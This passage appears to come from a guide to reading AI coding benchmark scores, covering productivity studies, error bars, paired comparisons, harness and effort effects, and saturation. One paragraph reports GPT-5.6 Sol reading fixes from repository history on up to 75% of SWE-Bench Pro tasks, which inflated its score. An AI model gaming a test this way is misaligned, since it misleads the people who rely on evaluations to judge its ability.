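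The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change did not rise. This is some evidence against a collapse in quality, but it counts only problems that somebody noticed and chose to fix by reversing the change. People also reviewed a smaller share of pull requests, down from 89% to 68%, while automated review grew from about 19% to 84%.

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from a year earlier, when fewer people had such tools. Together, autocomplete, interactive agents and autonomous agents increased the number of commits, the sets of changes that programmers save as they work, by 180%. They increased the number of projects a developer worked on by 50%, and the number of releases, the finished versions that users can install,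 by only 30%. Across four app marketplaces, the number of new apps grew, but their total use did not.

Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking effect by the human work that remains, such as reviewing changes and preparing releases. In their model, code and human effort are poor substitutes, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.25. A simplified version with one stage and equal weights shows what this implies. If X is the amount of code and H the human effort, both 1 before AI, output is

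Y = (½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

With 180% more code (X = 2.8) and unchanged human effort, output rises by 24%, and even unlimited code would raise it by only 26%. A much better coding model would therefore hardly increase output further, even if its higher benchmark score were accurate.

For this reason, we can't use small gains in software releases to refute a high score, or large gains in pull requests to confirm one. Both studies also compare working with AI to working with less AI or none, whereas a leaderboard compares models. When He and colleagues tried to separate the effects of three model releases, they could not, because developers were using AI more every month anyway. A fictitious release that they dated August 2025 appeared to have as large an effect as the real ones. Demirer and colleagues did see commits by early users of Claude Code rise sharply after Opus 4.5 came out, which fits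 the idea that better models help, but these developers may also have been using AI more anyway.

The kind of code also matters. At He and colleagues' company, adopting AI raised output by 44% in repositories created since 2022 and by a statistically insignificant 12% in older ones. *Vibe Coding* (Michels, Abu Ghazaleh and colleagues, 2026) suggests that such a difference could explain most of the disagreement among productivity studies. The newer repositories also used more modern technology, so age may not be the cause.

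### A test of two models on the same developers

A US export control directive made a more direct comparison possible by cutting off access to Claude Fable 5 for 19 days from June 12, 2026, three days after its release. Most of its users switched to Claude Opus 4.8, which had scored 10.8 points lower on SWE-Bench Pro. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) compared 297 of these users with 8,908 developers who had never used Fable 5. With access to Fable 5, the share of pull requests merged within a week was 1.4 points higher (95% interval −1.4 to +4.3). Across five ordinary model upgrades, the merge rate changed by −0.9 points (−1.9 to +0.2).

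Hua's title claims more than these numbers show. The Fable 5 users already had about 93% of their pull requests merged before the model existed, so no model could have added more than about seven points. Even if Fable 5 had halved the unmerged requests, the gain would have been under four points, which is within the interval. After access returned, only 27% of these developers' pull requests named Fable 5, which dilutes any effect further. Hua also compared pull requests merged per week before and after upgrades. The interval for that change runs from −4.9% to +10.2%, so a useful gain remains possible.

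The merges are weak evidence of code quality. In a sample of 2,019 pull requests, Hua found that developers did 95% of the merging on their own pull requests, and that 90% of the pull requests had no approval from anyone else. Most of Hua's developers were approving their own code, unlike METR's maintainers, who were judging other people's.

A better test would assign models to developers at random and let someone else decide what to merge. Such trials have become hard to run. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report*, a follow-up to its 2025 trial suggests that newer models speed developers up, but some developers declined to take part or kept some of their work out of the study, so the measured speedup is probably smaller than the real one.

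## Calculate the uncertainty in a score and in a gap

Even a benchmark with sound tasks and no leaked answers has a limited number of tasks, and a model's score depends partly on luck. A different set of similar tasks would give a somewhat different score, and so would a second run on the same tasks. Leading models often score only a point or two apart, and luck alone can usually produce a larger gap.

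### Two models that both score 50%

A score of 50% can mean that a model always solves half of the tasks and never solves the rest, or that it has an even chance on every task. Both pass@k and the stricter pass^k, which is the probability that all k attempts succeed, can distinguish these cases. With c successes in n attempts, the estimate of pass^k is C(c, k) / C(n, k).

| Measure | Half the tasks always solved | Every task solved half the time |
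|---|---|---|
| One attempt succeeds (pass@1) | 50% | 50% |
| At least one of five succeeds (pass@5) | 50% | 97% |
| All five succeed (pass^5) | 50% | 3% |

The last two figures in the right-hand column are 1 − 0.5⁵ and 0.5⁵. Pass@5 matters when you can check a result easily, for example with a script that reproduces the bug, because you can rerun the model until the script passes. If you want an agent to do the same kind of job every night without supervision, the relevant measure is pass^5.

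Real models fall between the two extremes. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) tested three open-weight models on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, using two harnesses and two settings of the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words. It ran each of the twelve combinations ten times, for 60,000 attempts in total. In one harness, Devstral-2 had a pass@1 of 63.5%, a pass@5 of 76.2% and a pass^5 of 49.1%. Given five attempts at each task, it would therefore solve about 49% of the tasks every time, 27% sometimes and 24% never. DeepSWE-preview, a model that happens to share its name with the DeepSWE benchmark, was less consistent. Its pass@1 was 34.4%, but in five attempts it would solve only 15.5% of the tasks every time and 37% sometimes.

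GPT-5.5, a stronger model, looks more consistent. Terminal-Bench publishes results for each task, and of the last 18 tasks in alphabetical order, GPT-5.5 solved 12 in all five runs, three in some runs and three in none. Buchanan and colleagues repaired two of the three it never solved, sam-cell-seg and torch-tensor-parallelism, so faulty tests may explain those two zeros.

### The standard error of a score

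Suppose a model makes one attempt at each of n tasks. Each result is 1 with probability p and 0 with probability 1 − p, so its variance is

p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p)

The average of n independent results has a variance n times smaller. The standard error is the square root of that:

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) is the standard reference on error bars for model evaluations. Miller treats a benchmark's tasks as a random sample from a much larger, imaginary population of similar tasks. The standard error is the typical distance between a model's score on the sample and the score it would get on the whole population. In about 95% of samples, the two scores are within 1.96 standard errors of each other.

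A benchmark is least precise for scores near 50%, because p(1 − p) is largest at one half. Benchmark makers usually want the best models to score in this middle range. With 100 tasks, the standard error is 5 points for a score of 50% and 3 points for 90%. The next table gives the standard error at 50% for several benchmarks, assuming a single run.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Standard error | 95% margin |
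|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierSWE 2 | 34 | 8.6 points | ±16.8 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 66 | 6.2 points | ±12.1 |
| FrontierCode 1.1 (Main) | 100 | 5.0 points | ±9.8 |
| DeepSWE 1.1 | 113 | 4.7 points | ±9.2 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 2.2 points | ±4.4 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (public) | 731 | 1.8 points | ±3.6 |

A score of 50% on Terminal-Bench 4.0 is therefore compatible with anything from 38% to 62% on similar tasks.

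### How much repeated runs help

Many testers run each task several times, which removes only part of the error. Miller splits the variance of a score into two parts. With K runs of each task,

variance = (V_tasks + V_runs / K) / n

V_tasks measures how much the model's chance of success varies from task to task, and V_runs measures how much results vary across repeated attempts at the same task. For pass/fail results, the two add up to p(1 − p).

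The two models that score 50% are the extreme cases. The model that always solves the same half of the tasks has a V_runs of zero, so its standard error on 100 tasks is 5 points however many times the tester repeats them. V_tasks is zero for the model with a 50% chance on every task, so five runs of 100 tasks count as 500 independent results, and the standard error is √(0.25/500), or 2.2 points. A score of 50% from five runs of 100 tasks can have a standard error anywhere between 2.2 and 5 points, and the tester needs task-level results to calculate it. It is 3.4 points if the chances of success are spread evenly between 0 and 1, as Miller assumes in an example.

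Bjarnason and colleagues measured run-to-run variation by repeating the whole benchmark ten times with nothing changed. The lowest and highest scores were 2.2 to 6.0 points apart, depending on the combination, and the standard deviation was between 0.7 and 1.8 points. The range of ten results is typically about three times their standard deviation, so a single run is usually off by much less than the range.

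We can use these figures to estimate V_runs. Devstral-2's scores had a standard deviation of 1.1 points between runs, while the formula gives a total standard error of 2.15 points for one run of 500 tasks at 63.5%. Variation between runs therefore accounts for (1.1 / 2.15)² = 26% of the variance, and the choice of tasks accounts for the rest. For DeepSWE-preview, variation between runs accounts for about half. If a model scored 50% on 100 tasks, averaging five runs would leave a standard error of 4.4 points with Devstral-2's proportions or 3.9 with DeepSWE-preview's, not much better than the 5 points from a single run.

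Bjarnason and colleagues found that a model can give different answers to the same task even at a temperature of zero, which in theory should make every answer the same. This is partly because of rounding differences in the computation. On one Django task at temperature zero, two runs of Qwen3-32B were identical for 93 tokens (words or parts of words) and then worded a sentence of the plan differently. One run then searched a single file and put the new code in the wrong place, while the other searched a whole directory and solved the task. A temperature of zero can also change what the benchmark measures. It lowered DeepSWE-preview's score in one harness from 31.4% to 20.4%, and Miller advises against using it to reduce noise.

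### These tasks or similar tasks

Whether V_tasks belongs in the error depends on what you want to know. If you want to know how a model would do on the same 100 tasks next time, only the variation between runs matters. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compares this case to a driving theory test whose questions are public. Someone choosing a model for work will give it other tasks, so the choice of tasks adds uncertainty too.

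Wang illustrates the difference with two models that answer 100 true-or-false questions without any randomness. One gets 50 right and the other 52. Repeating the test always gives the same scores, so the run-to-run error is zero. But on a different set of 100 questions, each model's score would typically change by about five, so the lead could easily reverse.

Some published intervals cover only the variation between runs. DeepSWE's leaderboard, according to Epoch AI, gives an interval of this kind based on four runs of each task. Wang calls the intervals in Terminal-Bench's original paper incorrect because they leave out the variation between tasks. That seems a little harsh, since such an interval is correct for the variation between runs, but most readers will assume it covers the variation between tasks too.

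Even the full standard error accounts only for variation among tasks that the same people might have produced by the same rules, so an error bar for FrontierCode doesn't show how much easier or harder a company's own tasks are.

### Why 640 runs can't replace more tasks

Specific Labs made the Real-SWE benchmark with private code licensed from other companies, so that no model could have seen the solutions. In one task, the model has to repair a billing service so that each invoice carries the right tax. *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) reports "640 scored rollouts", or graded attempts, but they come from only ten tasks. Eight models, each in its own developer's harness or a similar one, attempted every task eight times.

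Claude Fable 5.1 came first with 38.8%, or 31 of its 80 attempts. If those were 80 independent results, the standard error would be 5.4 points. If the model either always or never solved each task, there would be only ten independent results, one per task, and the standard error would be 15.4 points. (A score of 38.8% rules out this second case, since it isn't a multiple of 10%, but the model's actual behavior could be close to it.) If half of the variance came from differences between tasks and half from differences between runs of the same task, the standard error would be 11.6 points. Doubling the runs per task would then reduce it only to 11.2 points, while using the same 80 attempts on 80 different tasks would reduce it to 5.4.

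GPT-6 Astra came second with 33.8%, or 27 successful attempts. It trailed Fable 5.1 by four attempts, which is half the number made on each task. The 22.6-point gap between first and last place is only 18 attempts, so two or three tasks that suit one model and not the other could explain the whole gap. The Real-SWE results are good evidence that leading models often fail on this kind of private code, but weak evidence about which model is best at it.

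### Compare two models task by task

When two models attempt the same tasks, a tester can compare them on each task instead of comparing their totals. Suppose two models that score about 50% disagree on 20 of 100 tasks. The first solves 11 that the second fails, and the second solves 9 that the first fails, so the gap is 2 points. For each task, record +1 if only the first model succeeds, −1 if only the second does, and 0 if they agree. The average is 0.02, and the variance is 20/100 − 0.02² ≈ 0.2. The standard error of the gap is

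√(0.2 / 100) ≈ 0.045, or 4.5 points

A gap of 2 points with an error of 4.5 is no evidence that the first model is better. If the models were equally good, each disagreement would be like a coin toss, and 20 tosses split at least as unevenly as 11 to 9 about 82% of the time. The first model would have to win at least 15 of the 20 disagreements for the gap to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

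Treating the two scores as unrelated would give a larger error, √(5² + 5²) = 7.1 points. The paired error is smaller because the models mostly succeed and fail on the same tasks, with a correlation of 0.6 between their results in this example. Miller recommends paired comparisons wherever possible because they make the result more precise without extra runs.

Leaderboards rarely publish the task-level results that a paired comparison needs. From comparisons of many pairs of models, Wang found that if each model attempts each task once, the paired standard error of the gap is roughly the same as the standard error of one model's score. Without task-level results, readers can therefore use the margins in the table of benchmarks as a rough guide to how large a gap has to be. At scores near 50%, that is about 10 points on 100 tasks and 4.4 points on SWE-bench Verified.

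Repeated runs reduce the uncertainty in a gap more than the uncertainty in a single score. Differences in task difficulty partly cancel when we subtract one model's results from the other's task by task, and Wang finds that most of the remaining uncertainty usually comes from variation between runs. On HumanEval's 164 exercises, Wang estimates that for a gap to be statistically significant, two models scoring around 50% must be 11 points apart in an unpaired comparison, 8 in a paired one, and 2 to 4 in a paired one that averages over many runs.

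### Leaders a point apart

On FrontierCode 1.1, Claude Opus 5.5 led GPT-6 Astra by 54.6% to 53.3%, a gap of 1.3 points on 100 tasks. The formula for pass/fail results gives an upper limit on the error of rubric scores like these. If every score s lies between 0 and 1, then s² is never larger than s, and for a mean of μ,

variance = E[s²] − μ² ≤ μ − μ² = μ(1 − μ)

A rubric score's standard error is therefore no larger than that of a pass rate with the same mean. On FrontierCode it is only slightly smaller. If Opus 5.5's passing solutions earned about 93% of the points, as Sonnet 5's apparently did, the standard error for a single run would be 4.6 percentage points instead of 5.0.

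Lu and colleagues ran each model five times. For that number of runs, Wang's shortcut and the run-to-run shares estimated for Devstral-2 and DeepSWE-preview give a rough standard error for the gap of 2.2 to 3.8 points. The 1.3-point lead is well under one standard error, and a convincing lead would have to be about 4 to 7 points. The estimate relies on two older and weaker models, but no plausible correction would make 1.3 points convincing.

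Opus 5.5 also led on FrontierCode 2.0, by 2.7 points. If the two models were equally good, the same one would lead on both versions about half the time, so this adds little evidence that Opus 5.5 is better.

Developers often ignore the uncertainty in scores when they describe their results. In its announcement of SWE-2, Cognition says the model "beats" Grok 4.6 on FrontierCode 1.1 and DeepSWE 1.1 but "matches" GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5.1. On FrontierCode, SWE-2 was 2.0 points ahead of Grok 4.6 and 2.5 ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol. On DeepSWE, it was 5.5 points ahead of Grok 4.6 and 5.6 ahead of Fable 5.1. The score differences alone don't justify using different verbs, and both FrontierCode gaps are small enough to be due to chance.

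Settling such close contests would take far more data than testers collect. According to Bjarnason and colleagues, detecting a true 2-point difference on SWE-bench Verified with 80% probability takes about nine runs per model, and a 1-point difference takes 36, assuming a typical run-to-run deviation of 1.5 points on 500 tasks. On 100 tasks, the deviation would be about 2.2 times as large, so a 2-point difference would take about 44 runs. Repeated runs only establish which model is better at those particular tasks. For a conclusion about similar tasks, Miller calculates that, under reasonable assumptions, a benchmark needs about 969 independent tasks to detect a 3-point difference, even with no variation between runs. By the same formula, a 1-point difference needs about 8,700.

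### Tasks from the same repository

The formulas so far assume that the tasks are independent. Tasks from one repository often aren't, because familiarity with the project, or trouble running its tests, tends to affect a model's results on all of them. Miller corrects for this with the clustered standard error, which adds a term for every pair of tasks in the same group. For DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered error was three times the simple one.

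If every repository contributes m tasks, and the results of two tasks from the same repository have a correlation of ρ, the standard error grows by a factor of

√(1 + (m − 1)ρ)

If the correlation between tasks from the same repository were 0.1, DeepSWE's error would hardly change, because its 113 tasks come from 91 repositories. FrontierCode has about four tasks per repository, so its error would grow by 15%. SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks come from only 11 repositories, about 66 from each, so its error would nearly triple, from 1.8 points to 5.1. That would make it about as precise as a benchmark with 97 unrelated tasks. The true correlation is unknown, but it is unlikely to be negligible, because some models do far better on one of those repositories than on another.

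When two models are compared, clustering matters less if both do worse on the same repositories, because the shared difficulty cancels out in the gap between their scores. It still matters if, for example, one model is better at Django and the other at scikit-learn. *evalci* (2026) describes a Python library that computes paired and clustered errors from task-level results.

### Why the highest score is probably too high

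A leaderboard with ten models contains 45 pairs. If all ten models were equally good and a reader tested every pair at the 5% level, about two pairs would appear to differ significantly. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) extends Miller's methods to more than two models and concludes that claims about rankings need a correction for the number of comparisons.

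The model in first place is also likely to have been lucky, so its score probably overstates its ability, an effect statisticians call the winner's curse. If ten models would each solve 50% of an endless supply of tasks, the best score among them on a benchmark of 100 tasks would average 57.7% if their results were independent, and about 55% if they had the correlation of 0.6 from the paired example.

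In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) estimated how much luck inflates the top score on SWE-bench Verified. They used a leaderboard from February 2026 with 173 entries, each a model in a particular harness. They drew 268 tasks at random from the benchmark's 500, allowing repeats, ranked all the entries on that sample, and compared the winner's score on the sample with its score on the full benchmark. They repeated this 5,000 times, averaged the differences, and scaled the result to the size of the full benchmark.

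Two entries, both using Claude Opus 4.5, tied for first place with 79.2%. Xu and colleagues estimate that this score is 0.9 points too high. Taking repositories into account changed the correction by less than 0.1 points. In the resampling, the two leaders each came first about 30% of the time, and the third-place entry came first 26% of the time. With 80% intervals, the benchmark can't reliably rank the 13 entries in the leading group. With 95% intervals, that group grows to 24.

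To check the method, Xu and colleagues split the tasks in each of 14 benchmarks in half, picked the leader on one half and scored it on the other. The leader's two scores differed by an average of 2.4 points before the correction and 0.7 after it.

The highest score on SWE-bench Verified rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those rises were smaller than 0.9 points. Most of those seven records were doubtful when they appeared. The year's total gain is much less doubtful because it was far larger than the bias.

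The bias shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks, so halving it takes four times as many tasks. All else equal, a benchmark with 100 tasks would overstate its leader's score by about 0.9 × √5 = 2 points. FrontierCode adds a second round of selection by publishing each model's score at the reasoning effort that did best. If a model had five equally good effort levels and run-to-run variation like that of Devstral-2 or DeepSWE-preview, picking the highest of the five averages would add 1.3 to 1.8 points. The increase is smaller when one level is clearly the best, and there is none for a model with only one level.

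## Check that the models were tested under the same conditions

Error bars account for chance, but not for differences in how testers ran the models. On SWE-Bench Pro, OpenAI reported 57.7% for GPT-5.4 and Anthropic reported 53.4% for Claude Opus 4.6, so GPT-5.4 appeared to lead by 4.3 points. When CAIS ran both models itself, Opus 4.6 led by 6.2 points, with 56.7% to GPT-5.4's 50.5%. Both gaps exceed the roughly 3.6 points needed for statistical significance on 731 independent tasks, even though they favor different models.

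A leaderboard score depends on the model, its reasoning effort, its harness and the machine used for the test. An attempt succeeds only if the model reasons long enough to find a workable approach, the harness lets it carry out that approach, and the machine has enough memory and time to finish. Gorinova, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that comparing two such scores means comparing whole systems rather than just models.

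CAIS used Terminus-2, a harness that gives every model a command line and no other tools. When CAIS switched GPT-5.4 to OpenAI's own harness, Codex, the score rose to 54.7%. The harness accounts for about 4 of the 7 points between CAIS's first result and OpenAI's. The other 3 could come from chance, the machine, or the steps CAIS took to block access to published fixes.

### When extra memory raises the score

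In February 2026 Anthropic noticed that its own Terminal-Bench 2.0 scores didn't match the official leaderboard. Up to 6% of tasks were failing because of errors in the containers, the isolated environments where the tasks run, and most of these errors were unrelated to the model's ability. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* explains the cause. The benchmark recommends an amount of memory and processing power for each task. Anthropic's system guaranteed that amount but killed any container that exceeded it, even briefly, whereas the official leaderboard's system tolerated short peaks.

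Anthropic then ran the same Claude model in the same harness on the same tasks under six resource settings, from exactly the recommended amount (1x) to no limit.

| Limit | Infrastructure errors | Success rate compared with 1x |
|---|---|---|
| 1x | 5.8% | – |
| 3x | 2.1% | about 2 points higher |
| None | 0.5% | 6 points higher |

Up to 3x, the extra resources mainly prevent crashes. The error rate fell by 3.7 points, but the success rate rose so little that chance could explain it (p = 0.40), because most of the attempts that had crashed would have failed anyway. Above 3x, the extra resources also help the model solve tasks. The error rate fell by another 1.6 points and the success rate rose by almost 4. Even if every prevented crash had become a success, about two points of that rise must have come from attempts that would otherwise have finished and failed.

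One task, bn-fit-modify, requires fitting a Bayesian network, a kind of statistical model, to data. Some AI models start by installing a large set of Python packages, and under a tight memory limit the container runs out of memory before they write any of the solution. Others write the mathematics from scratch, which needs very little memory. A generous limit helps only the first group, so changing the limit can change which model scores higher.

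The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where five times the memory raised the score by 1.54 points over 227 tasks with ten attempts each. Anthropic advises readers to be skeptical of any lead under three points until they know that the testers used matching resources. That threshold is too low for Terminal-Bench 2.0, because a single run of its 89 tasks has a standard error of 5.3 points when the score is near 50%, even on identical machines. Terminal-Bench has since used Anthropic's method to set the limits for version 4.0, which allows eight hours per task.

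### Effort settings with the same name

*ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models at three effort levels in five harnesses. Its 100 tasks are everyday computer jobs, such as choosing a restaurant from conflicting records, rather than programming, but the models work through the same kinds of harness used for coding. The table shows results for four of the models, averaged over the harnesses.

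| Model | Lowest effort | Middle | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.1% | 63.2% | 64.3% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 60.4% | 59.4% | 56.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 38.3% | 49.7% | 52.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 29.8% | 35.1% | 48.9% |

Opus 5.5 beats Sonnet 5.5 at every effort level, but a leaderboard that listed Opus at its lowest effort and Sonnet at its highest would show Sonnet 10.6 points ahead.

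The effect can be just as large in programming. *GameASG-Bench* (2026) ran DeepSeek-V4-Flash in Claude Code on 47 game-development tasks, and it solved 7 at low effort, 19 at high and 18 at maximum. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol solved 76 of 89 Terminal-Bench tasks at high effort and 73 at extra-high. At extra-high, it failed eight tasks it had solved at high effort and solved five it had failed. If the two settings were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur 58% of the time, so this is no evidence that extra-high effort does harm. It does suggest that more thinking helps little once a model is near its best.

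A higher effort setting can raise a model's score partly because the model looks up more answers when the test leaves them accessible. When the repository's stored history contained the fix, GPT-5.6 Sol read it on 15.9% of SWE-Bench Pro tasks at low effort and on 75.0% at extra-high. Without that history and with restricted internet access, its extra-high score fell from 77.3% to 59.1%.

Two models can be run at effort settings with the same name and still be tested under different conditions. Sun and colleagues explain that some developers train the model to respond to a keyword, some cut off its reasoning at a limit, and some penalize long answers during training, so "high" on one model may not be equivalent to "high" on another. The setting may also fail to reach the model. Epoch AI found that one provider of OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss did not correctly receive the effort setting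 from the service that forwarded the requests, and the model performed the same at all three levels.

Cost per attempt is often a better basis for comparison. On ShellBench, GPT-6 Astra passed 62.5% of attempts at an estimated $1.10 each, and GPT-6.1 Sol passed 61.4% at $0.19. A hundred attempts with Astra would cost about $91 more than with Sol and produce roughly one more success.

### How much the harness changes

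Gorinova and colleagues list nine Terminal-Bench entries that all use Claude Opus 4.6. Their scores range from 58.0% in Anthropic's own Claude Code to 79.8% in ForgeCode, a difference of almost 22 points. Epoch AI reports that changing only the harness shifts SWE-bench Verified scores by up to 11% for GPT-5 and 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking.

Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, argue that most comparisons between harnesses use a single run in each, so nobody knows how much the score would have changed if the same harness had been run again. They ran seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, and also repeated runs with nothing changed. On the 45 hardest tasks of SWE-bench Verified, repeating a run changed the result on a median of 13% of tasks, and switching harness also changed a median of 13%. Switching model changed 26%. On a larger set of 445 tasks, eight of the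 twelve differences between two harnesses were within five points, and the average difference between Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent was 0.2 points.

They also found exceptions. With Qwen3.8-27B on the larger set, OpenCode trailed the other two harnesses by 8 to 9 points. OpenCode does not ask a model to continue when a response hits the length limit. 34 of its attempts ended that way, and 33 of them failed. Those failures are 7.4% of the tasks, nearly the whole deficit, although some of those attempts would probably have failed anyway. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the 45 hard tasks, but the two were less than two points apart on the larger set.

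The 22-point range is real, but an ordinary change of harness makes a smaller difference. The range is between the best and worst of nine entries, and a company that sells a harness can tune it to the benchmark before submitting a result. Faulty tasks also lowered the score of the worst entry, Opus 4.6 in Claude Code, which gained 12.1 points from the repairs in version 2.1, according to Terminal-Bench (2026).

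The harness affects scores more when a model lacks something the harness can provide. *Same Model, Different Harness* (Lewis, 2026) limited a model to about 20,000 tokens of text at a time and compared two versions of one harness. The model solved 43 of 169 tasks with the first version and 72 with the second, which shortened old command results as space ran out and stepped in when the model repeated itself or stalled. Strong models with plenty of room for text have less to gain from such changes.

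When models differ widely in ability, the choice of model affects scores far more than the choice of harness. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) estimates a gap of 45 points between the best and worst of eight models, and 9 points between the best and worst of four harnesses. But readers mostly want to compare the leading models, which are much closer together, and there the harness matters more. Among the five best models on ShellBench, the choice of harness explained 16.5% of the variation in scores, compared with 0.4% among eleven models.

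### One harness for all, or each maker's own

Evaluators disagree about what to hold fixed. Epoch AI says a standard harness is usually enough for comparing models, because adapting the harness to each model makes the comparison harder and tempts testers to tune it to the benchmark. To find out what the best systems can do, it recommends testing products such as Claude Code. The programmer Simon Willison similarly says that a SWE-bench leaderboard that gives every model the same prompt compares the models fairly but doesn't measure the quality of their harnesses.

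Even a shared harness can favor some models, because developers may train a model with particular tools, as Gorinova and colleagues point out. When CAIS tested GPT-5.4 mini on SWE-Bench Pro, it scored 38.3% in the Terminus-2 harness and 50.7% in Codex. The larger GPT-5.4 led it by 12.2 points in Terminus-2 but by only 4.0 in Codex, so the gap depended on the harness even between two models from the same company.

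ShellBench shows what each choice would do to a contest between two leading models. Pi is a harness from neither company.

| Harness | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.2 | Astra's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex for both | 64.7% | 60.0% | +4.7 |
| Pi for both | 65.3% | 61.0% | +4.3 |
| Claude Code for both | 55.4% | 63.0% | −7.6 |
| Each maker's own | 64.7% | 63.0% | +1.7 |

An OpenAI model graded 90 of the 100 tasks, which might favor Astra, but it graded them in every harness, so any bias is unlikely to explain why the order changes. Each figure averages nine attempts per task, so chance is also unlikely to explain a 12-point swing.

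A model doesn't always score highest in its maker's own harness. In Terminal-Bench 2.1 results listed by Snorkel AI, Gemini 3 Pro scored 65.8% in Google's Gemini CLI and 73.9% in Terminus 2. METR (2026) measured how long a task Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 could handle, and found no significant advantage for Claude Code or Codex over METR's general-purpose harnesses. Anthropic and OpenAI have each released several models since that test.

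The best harness for comparing models depends on the decision. Someone choosing between subscriptions to Codex and Claude Code should compare each model in its maker's harness, because that is the product they would be buying. A company building a model into its own software learns more from results in a common harness, preferably one similar to its own. A claim that one model is better at programming in general needs both kinds of result, and it is convincing only if that model leads in several harnesses.

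Some tables mix the two approaches. For Terminal-Bench, Epoch AI lists only each model's result with its best harness. Opus 4.6 would therefore appear with the highest of its nine scores, while a model with a single entry has only that score. Because of the winner's curse, this favors models that many companies have submitted.

### Who ran the test and what they disclosed

An AI company that tests its own model knows how to make it perform well and has a reason to publish its best result. An outside tester has less incentive to report a high score but may set the model up badly. Brand and Denain measured a 33% success rate for DeepSeek R1-0528 on SWE-bench Verified, while DeepSeek reported 57.6% using a different harness. Some models in Brand and Denain's runs often failed to use the tools the harness provided. An independent score is not automatically more accurate, and readers need to know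 how the test was run to judge it.

Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page is a good example of disclosure. It describes the prompt, tools, token limits and blocked internet access, and records each change to the setup. CAIS states that each task had 8 processors, 16 GB of memory and 100 minutes.

Companies disclose much less about their internal benchmarks. OpenAI published only its own models' scores on Expert-SWE. *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) gives a median of 20 hours of human work per task but not the number of tasks, so outsiders can't calculate whether GPT-5.5's 4.6-point lead over GPT-5.4 exceeds chance. Ganhotra notes that Anthropic likewise compared Claude Opus 4.7 only with its own previous model on an internal coding test. Such results may well show that a company's new model beats its old one, but they can't show how it compares with other companies' models.

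The footnotes about memorization are also hard to use. OpenAI writes that "labs have noted evidence of memorization" on SWE-Bench Pro, and Anthropic writes that its screens "flag a subset of problems". A reader would need to know how many problems and what the score is without them. GPT-5.5 trailed Opus 4.7 on SWE-Bench Pro by 58.6% to 64.3%, so OpenAI's warning casts doubt on a competitor's lead as well as on OpenAI's own score.

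Ganhotra proposes a rule, "no leaderboard without an audit trail". Every score would come with an account of how people reviewed the tasks, which ones they removed, any unstated requirements in the tests, how the testers limited leaks, and how much uncertainty remains. If part of the benchmark is cleaner than the rest, the publisher would also report a separate score for that part. The rule would cover internal benchmarks too. Gorinova and colleagues want leaderboards to require the versions of the model, harness, environment and dataset, along with at least one run that changes something other than the model. These details about the run would complement Ganhotra's audit trail, which mostly describes the benchmark.

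Publishing an audit trail for SWE-bench Verified and the public part of SWE-Bench Pro would add little risk of giving tasks away, because the tasks and their fixes are already public. A list of what the hidden tests require could lead a later model to name its function `get_annotation`, but OpenAI could mark a task as broken without explaining what would pass it.

Private tasks protect against memorization only as long as they stay secret. But a publisher can keep them secret and still disclose how many there are, how it chose and graded them, the error margin and how many tasks an audit rejected. It can also release a sample, and Koc and colleagues have designated 20 of ShellBench's 100 tasks for publication. If a publisher picks 20 of 100 tasks at random and outsiders find none broken, they can rule out a benchmark as faulty as SWE-Bench Pro, where about 30% of tasks were broken. They can't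 rule out a smaller problem, since if 12 of the 100 tasks were broken, a random 20 would include none of those 12 about 6% of the time. An outside auditor could inspect the remaining tasks in confidence and publish only totals.

### What must match

Before comparing two scores, check these conditions:

- Benchmark version. On Terminal-Bench, a new first number means that testers have to run the models again, and a new second number means that they have to regrade the old runs.
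- Task subset. On SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI tested GPT-5 on 477 tasks, Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 489, and Epoch AI uses 484. Epoch AI estimates that its 16 missing tasks change a score by about 0.1 points, and they could change it by at most 3.2.
- Harness and its version. Epoch AI's scores rose significantly in February 2026, when it upgraded its harness, environments and token limits.
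- Reasoning effort, or the cost per task if the settings aren't equivalent.
- Attempts, and whether the score is their average or counts any success.
- Time and memory limits, including what happens when a task briefly exceeds them.
- Internet access, and access to the repository's later history.
- Evaluator. If two evaluators ran the tests, look for a model that both of them tested and see how far apart their scores are.

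## Judge what a saturated benchmark still shows

Scores on a benchmark can stop rising because models have solved its tasks, because the only unsolved tasks are broken, or because models have stopped improving at the kind of work it tests. A leaderboard looks much the same in all three cases, with several models bunched at the top and each new one adding a point or less. Even careful testing under identical conditions doesn't show which explanation is right.

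### Three reasons for a plateau

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, call a benchmark saturated if its best models are statistically indistinguishable and also close to the highest attainable score. If only the first condition holds, they call it stagnated. They measure how tightly the top five scores cluster with the index

S = exp(−R²), where R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

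Here s₁ and s₅ are the best and fifth-best scores, and SE is the standard error of the gap between them. S approaches 1 as the gap closes. By this measure, 29 of 60 widely used language-model benchmarks were highly saturated (S of at least 0.7).

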